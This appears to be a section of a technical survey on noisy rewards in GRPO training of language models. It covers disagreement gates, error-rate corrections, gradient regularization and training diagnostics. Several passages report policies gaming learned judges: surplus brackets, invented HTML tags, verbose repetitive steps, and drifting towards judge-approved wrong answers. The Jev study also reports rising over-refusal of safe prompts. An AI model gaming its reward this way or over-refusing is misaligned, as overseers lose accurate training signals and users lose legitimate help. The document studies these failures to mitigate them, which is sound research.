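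These figures assume that r* means a correct final answer. If it means sound reasoning, the errors on passing responses come from the outcome check. In the samples from Ye and colleagues, about 65% of the low-scoring correct responses had sound reasoning, compared with 74% of all correct responses. Suppose that half of all responses pass and that no failing response has sound reasoning, so that 37% of responses are sound overall. Low-scoring passes are then sound slightly less often than the average pass but much more often than the average response. Whether lowering their probability helps therefore depends on the baseline. It helps if the update compares passes only with other passes, and hurts if it compares them with the whole group.

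### Estimating the sign

The condition depends on r*, which the developer can't observe. Using the outcome reward in its place makes the test circular. If the check rejects a response and a pass/fail judge accepts it, the judge's push is positive and the outcome advantage is negative, so their product is negative. The product is also negative when the check accepts and the judge rejects. A gate that measures harm by the outcome reward will always discard the judge's score when the two disagree. To learn whether discarding it helps, a developer needs outside evidence, such as a hand-checked sample of disagreements.

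The sign of a bonus's effect can be hard to estimate even when the true reward is available. In simulations, Pham and colleagues used a gate that adds the bonus only when its estimated effect is positive. With exact calculations in 1,000 random environments, a good bonus raised the success rate by 12.5 points with the gate, compared with 13.0 without it. When they reversed the ranking used to build the bonus, the gate cut the loss from 5.7 points to 0.1.

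The gate's estimate became unreliable when the simulation normalized the advantages with and without the bonus separately, much as GRPO would. Across 800 random environments, the estimate had the same sign as the actual effect in only 50.4% of cases, so almost half of the gate's decisions would have been wrong. In a separate test with 2,048 samples, the signs agreed in 51.2% of cases, and in 88.0% when both updates used the same scale.

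With that many samples, noise is an unlikely explanation. The gate was estimating the wrong quantity. Removing part of the judge's score changes the group's standard deviation, which also rescales the outcome reward's contribution to the update, and that contribution no longer cancels. More samples correct neither this problem nor a biased estimate of A*.

A cautious gate can activate only when the estimated effect exceeds its margin of error. In 200 simulated environments with a target of 5% false activations, such a gate activated wrongly in 2.2% of cases with 64 samples and 5.2% with 1,024. Its agreement with the exact gate rose from 48.6% to 92.2% over the same range, so with few samples it was safe but missed many chances to help. A GRPO group usually has only 8 or 16 rollouts, so such a gate would have to pool rollouts from many prompts.

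Results on real games were less clear. On ten Atari games, the gated agent averaged 160% of human level over three runs, compared with 147% for the ungated bonus and 143% for no bonus. Its lead over no bonus in the three runs was +14.7, −1.2 and +38.9 points. In a cyber-defense task, the estimated effect was close to zero, and the gate removed a small gain from the ungated bonus.

### Gates that keep the disagreement

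Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, tested gates that do the opposite and use the second reward mainly where there is disagreement. They computed that reward by sampling, not with a learned judge. They cut each response into six segments, sampled four continuations from each cut, and credited each segment with the change in the share of continuations that reached the correct answer. The policy was a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained for 32 updates.

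Their sign-opposition gate keeps a segment's credit only if its sign is opposite to that of the response's outcome advantage, for example when a failed response contains a good step. In 32 paired runs with a weight of 1, accuracy was 0.008 higher with the gate than with outcome-only training (95% interval −0.004 to +0.021). The gated run did worse in 13 of the 32 pairs.

The second gate, called rollout disagreement, multiplies each segment's credit by f(1 − f), where f is the share of continuations from the segment's end that succeed. The disagreement is among the continuations, so a segment counts most when half of them succeed. At a weight of 3, the gated reward beat the ungated one by 0.056, with an interval from +0.007 to +0.094. The comparison used only five pairs of runs, though, and a paired t-test gave p = 0.089.

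That comparison also makes the gate look better than it was. Training with the ungated reward ended 0.064 below outcome-only training, and training with the gated reward ended 0.007 below it. The gate undid most of the damage from weighting the reward too heavily, but leaving the reward out would have worked as well. A lower weight might have worked too, since training with the ungated reward at weights of 1 or less ended within 3 points of outcome-only training.

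Both gates change the total amount of credit as well as its placement. The code centers the credit after masking, which can put some credit back on segments that the gate had cleared. Setting a judge score to 0 causes a similar problem. Singh and colleagues didn't train a version that keeps only the agreeing credit, so their experiments don't test whether ignoring a reward on disagreements helps.

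### What dropping does to the gradient

If the training code averages rewards only over the rollouts it keeps, dropping a rollout is equivalent to giving it the average reward of the others. The policy then follows the gradient of an altered reward, in which every response the gate drops earns that average. Because a disagreement gate chooses rollouts by content, it never reinforces correct solutions that the judge dislikes or penalizes wrong ones that the judge likes. A gate that chose at random would only make the expected update smaller.

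Dropping rollout 3 differs from ignoring the judge, because outcome rewards alone would give it an advantage of −0.58, and dropping it raises that to 0. A policy that learns to fool the judge therefore gets no reward for it but avoids the penalty for being wrong. Dropping every rollout for a prompt is safer in this respect, because it changes how much the prompt counts but not the direction of its update.

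Ye and colleagues use two safeguards when they drop rollouts. Their method, PROF (process consistency filter), uses a process reward model to select rollouts but computes the advantages from the outcome reward alone. The policy generates eight responses per prompt, and the update uses four of them, split as evenly between passes and failures as the group allows. Among the passes, PROF keeps those with the highest average step scores. One version, PROF-POS, chooses the failures at random, while the other, PROF-BOTH, is meant to keep the failures with the weakest steps.

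In the running example, both versions keep rollouts 1 and 2, because only two responses in the group are correct. The filter can discard correct responses only when a group has at least three, so it can't remove scarce correct responses on hard prompts the way a fixed threshold on the gap does.

The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks. The sum adds the average step score, weighted by 0.8, to the outcome reward.

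| Policy | Outcome only | Sum | PROF-POS | PROF-BOTH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | 37.2% | 35.3% | 40.2% | 39.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 49.9% | 47.3% | 50.6% | 51.7% |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 23.6% | 15.7% | 25.4% | 22.7% |

The sum did worse than outcome-only training with all three models. With the 7-billion-parameter model, responses kept getting longer, apparently because verbose, repetitive steps raised the average step score. Singh and colleagues got even worse results with the same process reward model. When they added the outcome reward to its step rewards, the policy stopped putting its answers in the required box, and accuracy fell to 4.0%, compared with about 41% for outcome-only training.

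PROF generated twice as many responses as the baseline in these runs, but it still scored higher when Ye and colleagues matched the estimated compute. Random filtering did only slightly better than outcome-only training, so most of the gain seems to come from using the process reward model to select responses. It is less clear how much the even split of passes and failures contributes. A variant that kept the original mix averaged 50.6% with the 7-billion-parameter model, but its scores exactly match PROF-POS's on four of the five benchmarks, which may be a copying error.

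The filter performed worst when it ranked passes and failures together. It removed too many failures, probably because their correct steps raised their average scores. This fits the earlier point about baselines, that step scores are more useful for comparing passes with each other than with failures.

The filter also puts some optimization pressure on the judge. When Ye and colleagues kept four responses but increased the number generated to as many as 16, accuracy rose and then fell. With PROF-POS, which uses the judge only on passes, accuracy held up longer as the number grew. PROF-POS was also the only version to beat outcome-only training with the Llama model, for which a process reward model trained on Qwen responses is probably less reliable. Claude found flaws in 6% of correct test responses after PROF training, slightly fewer than the 8% after outcome-only training.

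### Disagreement between two judges

In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) drop rollouts when two learned judges disagree. They use no outcome check. Both judges rate each answer to a medical or scientific question against a list of criteria. If the ratings differ by more than a fraction τ of the scale, the rollout receives the mean reward of the other rollouts in its group, so its advantage is zero. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy for 100 steps, with eight rollouts per group.

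On HealthBench, the policy trained on the average of two judges' ratings scored 0.307, and dropping disagreements at τ = 0.30 raised this to 0.347. With a second pair of judges, where the more confident judge got more weight, the score rose from 0.330 to 0.364. The best policy trained with a single judge scored 0.339. GPT-4o-mini graded the answers and was also one of the training judges, but the top-scoring policy still ranked first when a model from another family graded the answers.

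The results depended heavily on the threshold. These scores are for the first pair of judges, on a subset of 1,000 HealthBench prompts where the untrained model scored 0.266:

| Threshold τ | Share of rollouts dropped | Score |
|---|---|---|
| No dropping | 0% | 0.314 |
| 0.35 | 2% | 0.273 |
| 0.30 | 5% | 0.330 |
| 0.25 | 9% | 0.301 |
| 0.15 | 14% | 0.251 |

Dropping 2% of rollouts lowered the score by 0.041, while dropping 5% raised it by 0.016. This pattern has no obvious mechanism, and differences between training runs are a more likely cause. The second pair of judges also did best at a threshold of 0.30, which is some evidence that the threshold matters. But at 0.25 that pair scored 0.235, compared with 0.331 without dropping, so a slightly wrong threshold can lower the score by more than the right one raises it.

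On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with known answers, the method scored 41.2% and the best single judge 40.6% over five training runs. The difference was not statistically significant. When Liu and colleagues re-tested one trained model per method with the answer choices in ten different orders, the scores were 39.3% and 38.4%, which were also too close to distinguish.

One of their control experiments comes closest to combining a reward with a separate gate. GPT-4o-mini alone supplied the reward, and the second judge only helped decide which rollouts to drop. The HealthBench score rose only from 33.9% to 34.2%, so most of the full method's advantage depended on combining the two judges' ratings as well as filtering rollouts.

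The disagreements were also one-sided. In four further runs with GPT-4o-mini and a newer DeepSeek model, GPT-4o-mini gave the higher rating in 99.61% of the dropped rollouts. One dropped response contradicted a criterion marked as essential, and the two judges rated it 4.99 and 1.96 out of 5. When one judge is nearly always more lenient, a disagreement is a sign that the response deserves a low score, but dropping the response gives it an average score.

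Substituting the group mean can be applied directly to an outcome check and a judge, but the reason for doing so is weaker. Two judges that rate the same criteria are estimating the same thing, so without further evidence neither should take priority. An outcome check and a judge often measure different things, and a rule-based check on mathematics is nearly always right when it accepts an answer. Dropping that pass because the judge gives the answer a low score discards the more reliable of the two signals.

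Liu and colleagues also tried to reuse the dropped rollouts by scoring them again later with the updated policy. With the first pair of judges and a small set of trainable weights, this lowered the score from 0.295 to between 0.248 and 0.284.

### Asking a better judge

A second opinion replaces the score s with a new score s′. By the same first-order argument, this helps when the average of (s′ − s) · A* over the re-scored rollouts is positive. So the new judge has to be better than the first on those rollouts, which are likely to be difficult, and the gate has to send it the rollouts on which the first judge made harmful mistakes.

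Most methods of this kind send a rollout to another judge when the first judge's verdict is uncertain. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from Xu and colleagues (2025), in which a fast reward model compares pairs of responses during policy-gradient training and passes the uncertain pairs to a strong language-model judge. The paper also cites a similar system for evaluation that beat a frontier judge on ordinary pairs but was less reliable on pairs designed to mislead through style.

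Their own experiments use Jev, a commercial judge that returns the probability that a response is harmful. If the larger of that probability and its complement is below 0.93, GPT-4o-mini decides instead with a verdict of 0 or 1. They trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO for 300 steps, with two runs per setting. The table shows final results for both runs, where lower is better:

| Policy and reward | Successful attacks on HarmBench | Refusals of safe but borderline prompts |
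|---|---|---|
| Llama, untrained | 28.7% | 28.7% |
| Llama, Jev only | 4.0% / 15.3% | 25.6% / 15.7% |
| Llama, Jev with delegation | 2.3% / 9.7% | 49.7% / 39.3% |
| Qwen, untrained | 24.0% | 17.9% |
| Qwen, Jev only | 5.3% / 4.7% | 47.8% / 76.9% |
| Qwen, Jev with delegation | 6.0% / 23.7% | 74.3% / 17.7% |

On Llama, delegation may have made the policy slightly safer, but the confidence intervals overlap. The policy also clearly refused more safe prompts. On Qwen, one of the two runs with delegation ended almost as vulnerable as the untrained model.

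The second judge was not good enough on the uncertain cases. In a human-labeled sample, it caught 7 of the 9 harmful responses that Jev was unsure about, but it also flagged 58.1% of the harmless ones. A stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, flagged 25.8% of those harmless responses. The change of scale from Jev's probabilities to the second judge's verdicts may have added to the problem. Early in training, rewards based on Jev's probabilities typically had a standard deviation of about 0.06 within the Llama groups that had any variation, so a single verdict of 0 among scores near 1 is an extreme value and will dominate the group's update.

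Another comparison also showed a difference between using a probability and a verdict as the reward. With Jev's probability as the reward, the share of responses that were harmful but confidently passed fell in all 11 runs, according to one reference judge, and the drop was significant in seven. When Lee and colleagues rounded the same probability to 0 or 1, that share rose by 1.5 and 1.7 points in two Llama runs. It also rose in the Llama runs with delegation, though not significantly.

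A gate on confidence does not send the first judge's confident mistakes to the second judge. In tests before training, Jev confidently passed 30 of 267 harmful responses and never confidently flagged a harmless one. Raising the threshold to 0.99 cut the confident misses from 11.2% to 1.9% of harmful responses, but sent 63% of all responses to the second judge. Asking a better judge about the confident cases may not help much either. Of 10 confidently passed responses that human annotators finally labeled harmful, GPT-4o-mini caught none, and GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 caught one each. The sample is small, and the two annotators often disagreed about such cases.

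Disagreement between the judge and an outcome check is a better trigger here because it doesn't depend on the judge's confidence. If the judge gives a failed response 0.99, a confidence gate accepts the score, while a disagreement gate sends the response to a second judge. The experiment with nine language-model judges suggests that the second judge will often repeat the mistake. Other kinds of evidence, such as additional test cases or a second answer checker, are less likely to share the first judge's errors.

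## Can known error be corrected in the gradient instead?

A correction uses every judge score, including those a gate would discard, but changes each score's value according to how often the judge errs. If a judge accepts many wrong responses, an acceptance is weaker evidence of correctness than it looks, and we can calculate how much weaker from the error rates. The idea comes from supervised learning, where researchers use it to train classifiers on labels with known error rates.

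### The backward correction

Recall that a pass/fail judge with random errors has an expected score of ρ+ + J·r*, where J = 1 − ρ+ − ρ− is the Youden index. Solving for r* suggests the corrected reward

r̂ = (s − ρ+) / (1 − ρ+ − ρ−)

The corrected reward is unbiased because the expected value of s is ρ+ + J·r*, and substituting that for s gives (ρ+ + J·r* − ρ+)/J = r*. With 10% false positives and 20% false negatives, J is 0.7, so an accepted response gets a reward of 1.29 and a rejected one gets −0.14. The average reward is then 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14 = 1 for a correct response and 0.1 × 1.29 − 0.9 × 0.14 = 0 for a wrong one, up to rounding.

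The cost is variance. For a wrong response the corrected reward has a variance of ρ+(1 − ρ+)/J², and for a correct one ρ−(1 − ρ−)/J². With equal error rates, this gives:

| ρ+ = ρ− | J | Acceptance becomes | Rejection becomes | Standard deviation for a given response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 | 1.13 | −0.13 | 0.38 |
| 20% | 0.6 | 1.33 | −0.33 | 0.67 |
| 30% | 0.4 | 1.75 | −0.75 | 1.15 |
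| 40% | 0.2 | 3.0 | −2.0 | 2.45 |
| 45% | 0.1 | 5.5 | −4.5 | 4.97 |

At error rates of 45%, averaging away the judge's noise takes about 176 times as many rollouts as at 10%.

Once we subtract the group mean, ρ+ drops out, and the correction only divides the raw verdict by J. This scales signal and noise equally, so it can't recover information that the judge's errors destroyed. It also doesn't change the direction of the expected reward gradient, which random errors leave intact. It does restore the balance between the reward and the KL penalty. Training with the correction is equivalent to keeping the raw verdicts and multiplying the KL weight by J and the learning rate by 1/J.

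### The forward correction

Cai and colleagues propose a second correction that needs only the false-negative rate. Instead of estimating the true reward, it multiplies each response's ∇ log π by a weight w:

w = ρ− for an accepted response, and w = ρ− − 1 for a rejected one

A correct response passes with probability 1 − ρ−, so its average weight is (1 − ρ−)ρ− + ρ−(ρ− − 1) = 0. A wrong response has an average weight of ρ+ρ− + (1 − ρ+)(ρ− − 1) = −J. On average, then, correct responses contribute nothing to the update, and wrong responses contribute a push to lower their own probability. Since the average of ∇ log π over all responses is zero, lowering the probability of wrong responses is equivalent to raising that of correct ones, and the expected update is J times the true gradient.

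That is also the expected update without any correction. The weight w equals s − (1 − ρ−), the raw verdict minus a constant, and subtracting a constant never changes the expected gradient. Cai and colleagues acknowledge this in an appendix, but argue that the constant still matters in practice because training uses finite batches, clipping and a KL penalty.

The correction changes the weights within individual groups. If the outcome check in the running example has a false-negative rate of 20%, the two passes get weights of +0.2 and the six failures get −0.8, compared with centred rewards of +0.75 and −0.25. The weights no longer add up to zero, and when every response in a group fails, the update now makes all eight less likely.

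### Why group normalization cancels both

Replacing every verdict s with a·s + b, where a is positive, does not change the advantages in ordinary GRPO, because subtracting the group mean removes b and dividing by the standard deviation removes a. Both corrections have this form, so applying either one to the rewards before normalization has no effect.

The correction therefore has to come after the normalization or replace part of it, and Cai and colleagues do the latter. For the backward correction, they subtract the mean of the other rollouts' corrected rewards and divide by a fixed or slowly moving scale. For the forward correction, they use w directly as the advantage, without subtracting a group mean.

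In a sum of two rewards, the correction survives normalization in mixed groups because it rescales only one of them. Correcting a pass/fail judge gives

centred R = centred r + (λ/J) · centred s

So the correction raises the judge's weight from λ to λ/J, and a worse judge gets a larger increase. Suppose the judge in the running example accepts rollouts 1 and 3 and rejects the rest. It has accepted one of six wrong responses and rejected one of two correct ones, so J = 1 − 1/6 − 1/2 = 1/3. The update reinforces rollout 3, which is wrong, once λ exceeds 0.33 with raw verdicts or 0.11 with corrected ones. When every response in a group fails, the correction cancels under ordinary GRPO, just as λ does.

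### Appeals against the outcome check

Cai and colleagues mainly apply their forward correction to the outcome check. At each training step, a small language model, TinyV, rechecks a random 10% of the responses that the rule-based checker rejected. If the checker accepted 400 responses and rejected 600, TinyV rechecks about 60. If it overturns five of those rejections, scaling up by ten gives an estimated 50 false negatives and an estimated false-negative rate of 50/(50 + 400), or 11%. A moving average smooths this rate from step to step, and the smoothed rate sets the weights.

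This uses a learned judge without adding its score to the reward. Its verdicts adjust how the outcome reward is treated, and a single bad verdict has little effect on the estimated rate. The paper is inconsistent about whether an overturned response also gets its reward back. One appendix describes the appeals as both restoring rewards and estimating the rate, while another describes them as only estimating the rate.

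The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks, using real checkers with no added noise. "Appeals only" restores the reward of overturned responses but doesn't correct the gradient.

| Policy | Untrained | Rule only | Judge only | Appeals only | Appeals and forward correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | 20.3% | 31.6% | 27.0% | 30.1% | 33.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 45.2% | 50.8% | 49.6% | 51.2% | 53.2% |
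| Llama-3.2 3B | 12.6% | 15.9% | 8.7% | 14.1% | 17.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 25.2% | 41.1% | 29.6% | 39.3% | 43.1% |

The full method beat the rule-based reward by 1.4 to 2.4 points with all four models. Compared with the rule-based reward, it made two models more likely to solve a problem at least once in eight attempts and the other two slightly less likely. Using the judge to restore rewards the rule had denied, which is the more obvious use of it, did worse than the rule alone with three of the four models. The judge, TinyV, probably overturned many correct rejections.

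The appeal statistics support the same conclusion. In the run with the smaller Qwen model, 9.3% of all rollouts were appealed, and TinyV overturned 27% of those rejections. If the system appealed one rejection in ten, the checker would have rejected about 93% of rollouts, and the estimated false-negative rate would be nearly 80%. Cai and colleagues' own audit of a rule-based checker found 52 wrongful rejections in 500 responses. The estimator counts every overturned rejection as a false negative, so even a fairly accurate judge inflates the estimate. Suppose 30% of responses are correct, the checker rejects a tenth of those, and the judge overturns all of these wrongful rejections but also accepts 10% of wrong responses. The estimated false-negative rate is then 27%, while the true rate is 10%.

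Since the rate only sets a constant, such a large error need not hurt. In a test with artificial noise and an actual false-negative rate of 20%, the forward correction performed about the same when given rates between 10% and 30%. The backward correction got worse when the supplied rates were too high, because it then divided by too small a number.

All this makes it doubtful that the gains come from knowing the error rate. The corrected runs also dropped GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which alone can change results. In one artificial-noise experiment, the false-positive rate was 20%, and the false-negative rate was 5% or 45% depending on the answer's format. Training on the uncorrected verdicts lowered average accuracy from 20.3% to 17.6%, while the backward and forward corrections raised it to 31.2% and 31.9%. But J was positive for both formats, and neither correction changes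 the direction of the expected reward gradient, so the 14-point gap must have some other source.

In a separate test with Llama, uncorrected noise cut the model's score on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions unrelated to the training, from 73.9% to 43.9%. With either correction, the score stayed at about 74%. Such a large drop on unrelated questions looks more like a result of unstable training than of learning the wrong mathematics.

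### Noise-corrected GRPO

*Noise-corrected GRPO* applies the backward correction to reward models. It assumes that the judge's error rates may vary between prompts but not between responses to the same prompt, and that J is positive. The experiments use a single pair of rates for all prompts.

Estimating those rates requires labels, so the researchers set aside 20% of the dataset, corrupt half of the correct answers, and count how often the reward model accepts a corrupted answer or rejects an intact one. They treat any score above zero as acceptance. They do this once, before training, on answers that the policy didn't write.

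To keep the correction from cancelling, the method either leaves out the standard deviation, as Dr. GRPO does, or replaces it with an estimate of how much the true rewards vary. With r̄ as the mean corrected reward in the group, this estimate is

Z = variance of r̂ − [ r̄ρ−(1 − ρ−) + (1 − r̄)ρ+(1 − ρ+) ] / J²

The second term is the variance that the judge's errors add. Z is correct on average but unreliable in small groups. With ρ+ = 20% and ρ− = 10%, a group with one acceptance in eight gives Z = −0.09, because the judge accepted fewer responses than would be expected from false positives alone. A negative divisor would reverse the update, so an implementation needs a positive floor on Z. The algorithm also divides by Z, whereas GRPO usually divides by a standard deviation, which would be the square root of Z.

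These are results for Dr. GRPO on GSM8K with artificial noise:

| ρ+ / ρ− | Qwen3 0.6B, uncorrected | Corrected | Llama-3.2 1B, uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 74.3% | – | 65.7% | – |
| 5% / 15% | 71.1% | 71.8% | 60.1% | 70.6% |
| 10% / 20% | 69.4% | 71.2% | 59.8% | 71.0% |
| 20% / 30% | 65.9% | 70.6% | 53.0% | 68.5% |
| 30% / 40% | 62.2% | 68.3% | 50.2% | 54.7% |
| 40% / 50% | 48.4% | 56.3% | 35.0% | 38.5% |

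The correction helped in every row, and the losses that remain at high noise are consistent with the growth in variance. With light noise, though, the corrected Llama policy beat the one trained on perfect rewards by about 5 points, which is surprising because the correction can at best reproduce the clean gradient on average. The researchers suggest that the method also regularizes training. Ordinary variation between runs could also explain the gap, and Gupta and Joshi list this paper among those whose central results rest on a single seed or a single pair of models.

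A test with ordinary GRPO confirms the cancellation. Accuracy was 75.7% without a correction and 75.4% when GRPO normalized the corrected rewards. Dividing by Z instead raised it to 77.9%, close to the 78.4% from clean rewards.

On GSM8K, with either of two real reward models as the judge, the correction raised Qwen's accuracy by about 2.3 points. It raised Llama's from 64.0% to 68.5% with one judge and from 52.5% to 59.2% with the other, AceMath-7B-RM. On APPS, a set of programming problems, the reward model accepted 53% of wrong programs, and the correction raised Qwen's score from 9.0% to 10.5% and Llama's from 8.6% to 8.7%.

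With one pair of error rates for all prompts, correcting AceMath's verdicts in Dr. GRPO amounts to multiplying every advantage by 1/0.588, or 1.7. The gain of 6.7 points is evidence that the uncorrected reward was too weak against the KL penalty. A developer might get the same gain by lowering the KL weight, without estimating any error rates, and a run with that change would show whether this is true.

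### Shrinking noisy groups instead

The backward correction enlarges the update when the judge is noisy. *Mitigating Think-Answer Mismatch in LLM Reasoning Through Noise-Aware Advantage Reweighting* (2025) proposes a method, S-GRPO, that shrinks the update in that case. It multiplies each group's advantages by a weight that minimizes their expected squared error, which adds some bias but reduces noise.

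The weight depends on how evenly the group splits between correct and wrong responses, because one wrong verdict distorts the advantages more in an unbalanced group. Suppose four of eight responses are correct and the check also accepts a wrong one. The correct responses' advantages fall from +1 to +0.77. If only one of eight is correct, the same mistake cuts the correct response's advantage from +2.65 to +1.73, and the wrong response also gets +1.73. The paper puts the extra distortion in unbalanced groups at up to 60%.

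In general, the factor that minimizes the squared error of standardized advantages is the correlation between the noisy and the true ones. With error rates of 10%, the earlier large-group formula gives a factor of roughly 0.8 for a group with half its responses accepted and 0.42 for one with an eighth accepted. The method therefore reduces the influence of hard prompts most, since their rare acceptances are the least trustworthy. This makes each update more accurate, but it also gives less weight to the prompts on which the policy has the most left to learn.

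The paper reports gains of 2% to 3% over GRPO across several models, and stable training at 20% noise, a level at which GRPO collapsed. Like the other two corrections, S-GRPO doesn't change the relative advantages within a group, so it can't give credit to a correct response that the check rejected.

### Gradient regularization

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback and Verifiable Rewards*, propose a method that needs no error rates. It subtracts a penalty from the average reward J(θ):

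maximize J(θ) − γ · |∇J(θ)|²

The penalty steers training towards flat regions, where small changes to the weights barely affect the judge's score. The reasoning is that a response that wrongly gets a high score often sits on a narrow peak. If a few extra brackets raise the score sharply but hardly change the quality of the answer, the jump must be the judge's error. The proof covers continuous actions and a true reward that varies smoothly. These conditions fit mathematics poorly, because changing one digit can make an answer wrong.

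To estimate the penalty's gradient, the system computes the policy gradient, moves the weights slightly along it, computes the gradient again on the same rollouts, and takes the difference. In one setup this raised the time per update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, which is small compared with the 7.4 seconds spent generating responses.

Ackermann and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K with two kinds of reward. One added a format reward to a rule-based correctness check. The other replaced the correctness check with a 1.5-billion-parameter judge that was given the right answer and scored responses from 1 to 5.

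| Reward and policy size | No regularization | KL penalty | Gradient regularization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule, 0.5B | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Rule, 1.5B | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| Judge, 0.5B | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Judge, 1.5B | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

Without regularization, the policy learned to exploit the judge by adding surplus brackets and invented HTML tags. Gradient regularization prevented most of the damage and beat the KL penalty in all four settings. It also helped when format and correctness rewards were summed, where the unregularized policy concentrated on the easier format reward. But it didn't make the judge as good a reward source as the rule, since both judge-trained policies ended below the unregularized rule-trained ones.

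Ackermann and colleagues warn that the method may favor flat errors. If a judge adds a little to the score for every extra sentence, its error has no narrow peak to avoid, so there is no reason to expect the penalty to counter the judge's bias toward length.

### When errors depend on the response

The backward and forward corrections both assume that the judge's errors depend only on whether a response is correct. When this assumption fails, as Cai and colleagues show, the covariance between the judge's errors and ∇ log π stays in the update, and knowing the average error rates isn't enough to remove it.

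The backward correction makes it bigger. With the pass/fail verdicts from the running example, J is 1/3, so an acceptance becomes 2.5 and a rejection becomes −0.5. The corrected rewards average 0.25, which is the true pass rate. But the centred reward for rollout 3, the wrong response that the judge accepted, rises from +0.75 to +2.25. If the judge accepted it for its confident tone, the correction triples the push towards that tone.

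The format-dependent test broke the assumption only mildly, because a policy can't gain much from a check that wrongly rejects some formats. According to Gupta and Joshi, nobody has tested either correction against a false positive that the policy can learn to trigger.

*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) tested a harder case, in which the answer key contains the model's own mistakes. Zhu and Kang started from a dataset of wrong answers by Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which earlier work had used to argue that training tolerates bad labels. In a sample of 20 of these answers, eight were actually correct. Zhu and Kang had GPT-5 Pro list all valid answers to each problem, compared the labels with them using a symbolic checker and a second model, and discarded 16.4% of the data. That left 12,769 problems with wrong keys. A manual check of 100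 found no mistakes in the filtering.

With half the labels wrong, the forward correction and four other algorithms meant to stabilize training did about as well as plain GRPO. On MATH-500, all of them ended more than 3 points below training on clean labels. Gupta and Joshi add that the forward correction failed even when it had the true noise rates.

Error rates averaged over prompts can give a positive J even when J is negative on some prompts. When the key holds a wrong answer, the check rejects every correct response, so ρ− is 1 on that prompt. If 40% of the wrong responses match the key, J is 1 − 0.4 − 1 = −0.4, and training pushes the policy towards the mistake. On prompts with a good key, J is 1. If half of the keys are wrong, and correct and wrong responses are equally common on both kinds of prompt, the pooled rates are ρ+ = 20% and ρ− = 50%, for a J of 0.3. Although these rates are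 accurate, a correction based on them scales every prompt by the same positive factor. It can't reverse the update on the bad prompts because the pooled rates don't identify them.

The problem doesn't show in the training reward, because the model easily arrives at its own wrong answers. Zhu and Kang report that with the noisy labels, the average training reward was 149% higher and the responses were less varied.

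A learned judge can produce the same situation even with a perfect answer key, if it doesn't see the key and accepts the same wrong solutions that the policy tends to produce. This is a real possibility when the two come from the same model family or learned from similar data, and Kohli found strongly correlated errors even among judges from different families. On prompts where the judge and policy share an error, J is negative, whatever its average elsewhere. Calibrating the judge on artificially corrupted answers would miss this, because the policy makes different mistakes. The appeals scheme is also vulnerable, since a judge that shares the policy's error will overturn correct rejections.

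Measuring error rates separately for each prompt type would help only if the shared mistakes cluster in types the developer can identify in advance. In Gupta and Joshi's survey, rechecking the labels was the only remedy that worked for wrong answer keys.

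## What can be observed without extra labels?

Rechecking labels requires experts or expensive models, so it helps to know first what can be learned from the training run itself. At every step, the training code already has each rollout's outcome reward, judge score and advantage. Five of the seven quantities below can be computed from these alone. Repeated scoring requires extra judge calls, and the gradient cosine requires extra backward passes, which compute a gradient from the advantages.

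| Quantity | Formula | Running example, λ = 1 | What it shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform groups | Groups with σr = 0, divided by all groups | None (the group is mixed) | How often the judge alone sets the direction |
| Spreads and correlation | σr, σs and ρ within each group | 0.43, 0.29 and 0.40 | The judge's relative weight, λσs/σr, and whether the two rewards compete |
| Judge's share of the update | (λ²σs² + λρσrσs) / σR² | 0.36 | How much of the variation in the summed reward comes from the judge |
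| Reinforced failures | Failed rollouts with a positive advantage, divided by all failed rollouts | 1 of 6 | How often the judge overrules the check |
| Disagreement | Share of rollouts that only the check accepts, and share that only the judge accepts | 1/8 and 1/8 | Whether the two rewards are drifting apart, and in which direction |
| Judge noise | Variance of repeated scores for the same rollout, divided by σs² | Needs rescoring | How much of the judge's signal is random |
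| Gradient cosine | cos(g_r, g_s) | 0.40 if the rollouts' gradients are perpendicular and equally long | Whether the two rewards move the weights the same way |

The variance of R is the sum of Cov(r, R) and λ·Cov(s, R), and the judge's share is the second term divided by that variance. The share is 1 in a uniform group, and it can be negative where the judge mostly disagrees with a stronger outcome reward. Ordinary GRPO gives every group with any variation the same total squared advantage, so the share for a batch is the average over those groups. If 60% of these groups are uniform and the rest look like the running example, the judge's share is 74% at λ = 1 and still 61% at λ = 0.1, which a developer who logs only λ would not see.

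It is best to count reinforced failures separately in mixed and all-fail groups. A high count is normal in all-fail groups, but in a mixed group, each reinforced failure is a response that the update made more likely even though the check rejected it.

Disagreement between the judge and the outcome check is most useful when tracked over time. If the share of rollouts that only the judge accepts keeps growing, the policy may be exploiting a weakness in the judge, or it may have switched to a correct notation that the check can't parse.

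Judge noise can be measured by scoring each rollout twice and averaging (s₁ − s₂)²/2 across rollouts. If the two scores typically differ by 0.2, the noise variance is 0.02. The judge's scores in the running example have a variance of 0.085, so about a quarter of that variance would be noise.

The last row requires actual gradients because the advantages alone reveal little about them. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, prove a bound that shows how little. Let γ be the correlation between two sets of standardized advantages, and let κ measure how unequal the rollouts' gradients are. It is the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue of their inner-product matrix, restricted to advantages that add up to zero. If the gradients are perpendicular and equally long, κ is 1. The bound is

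cos(g_r, g_s) ≤ [ κ(1 + γ) − (1 − γ) ] / [ κ(1 + γ) + (1 − γ) ]

Reversing the signs of one set of advantages also gives a lower bound. With γ = 0.40 and κ = 10, the gradient cosine can lie anywhere between −0.62 and +0.92.

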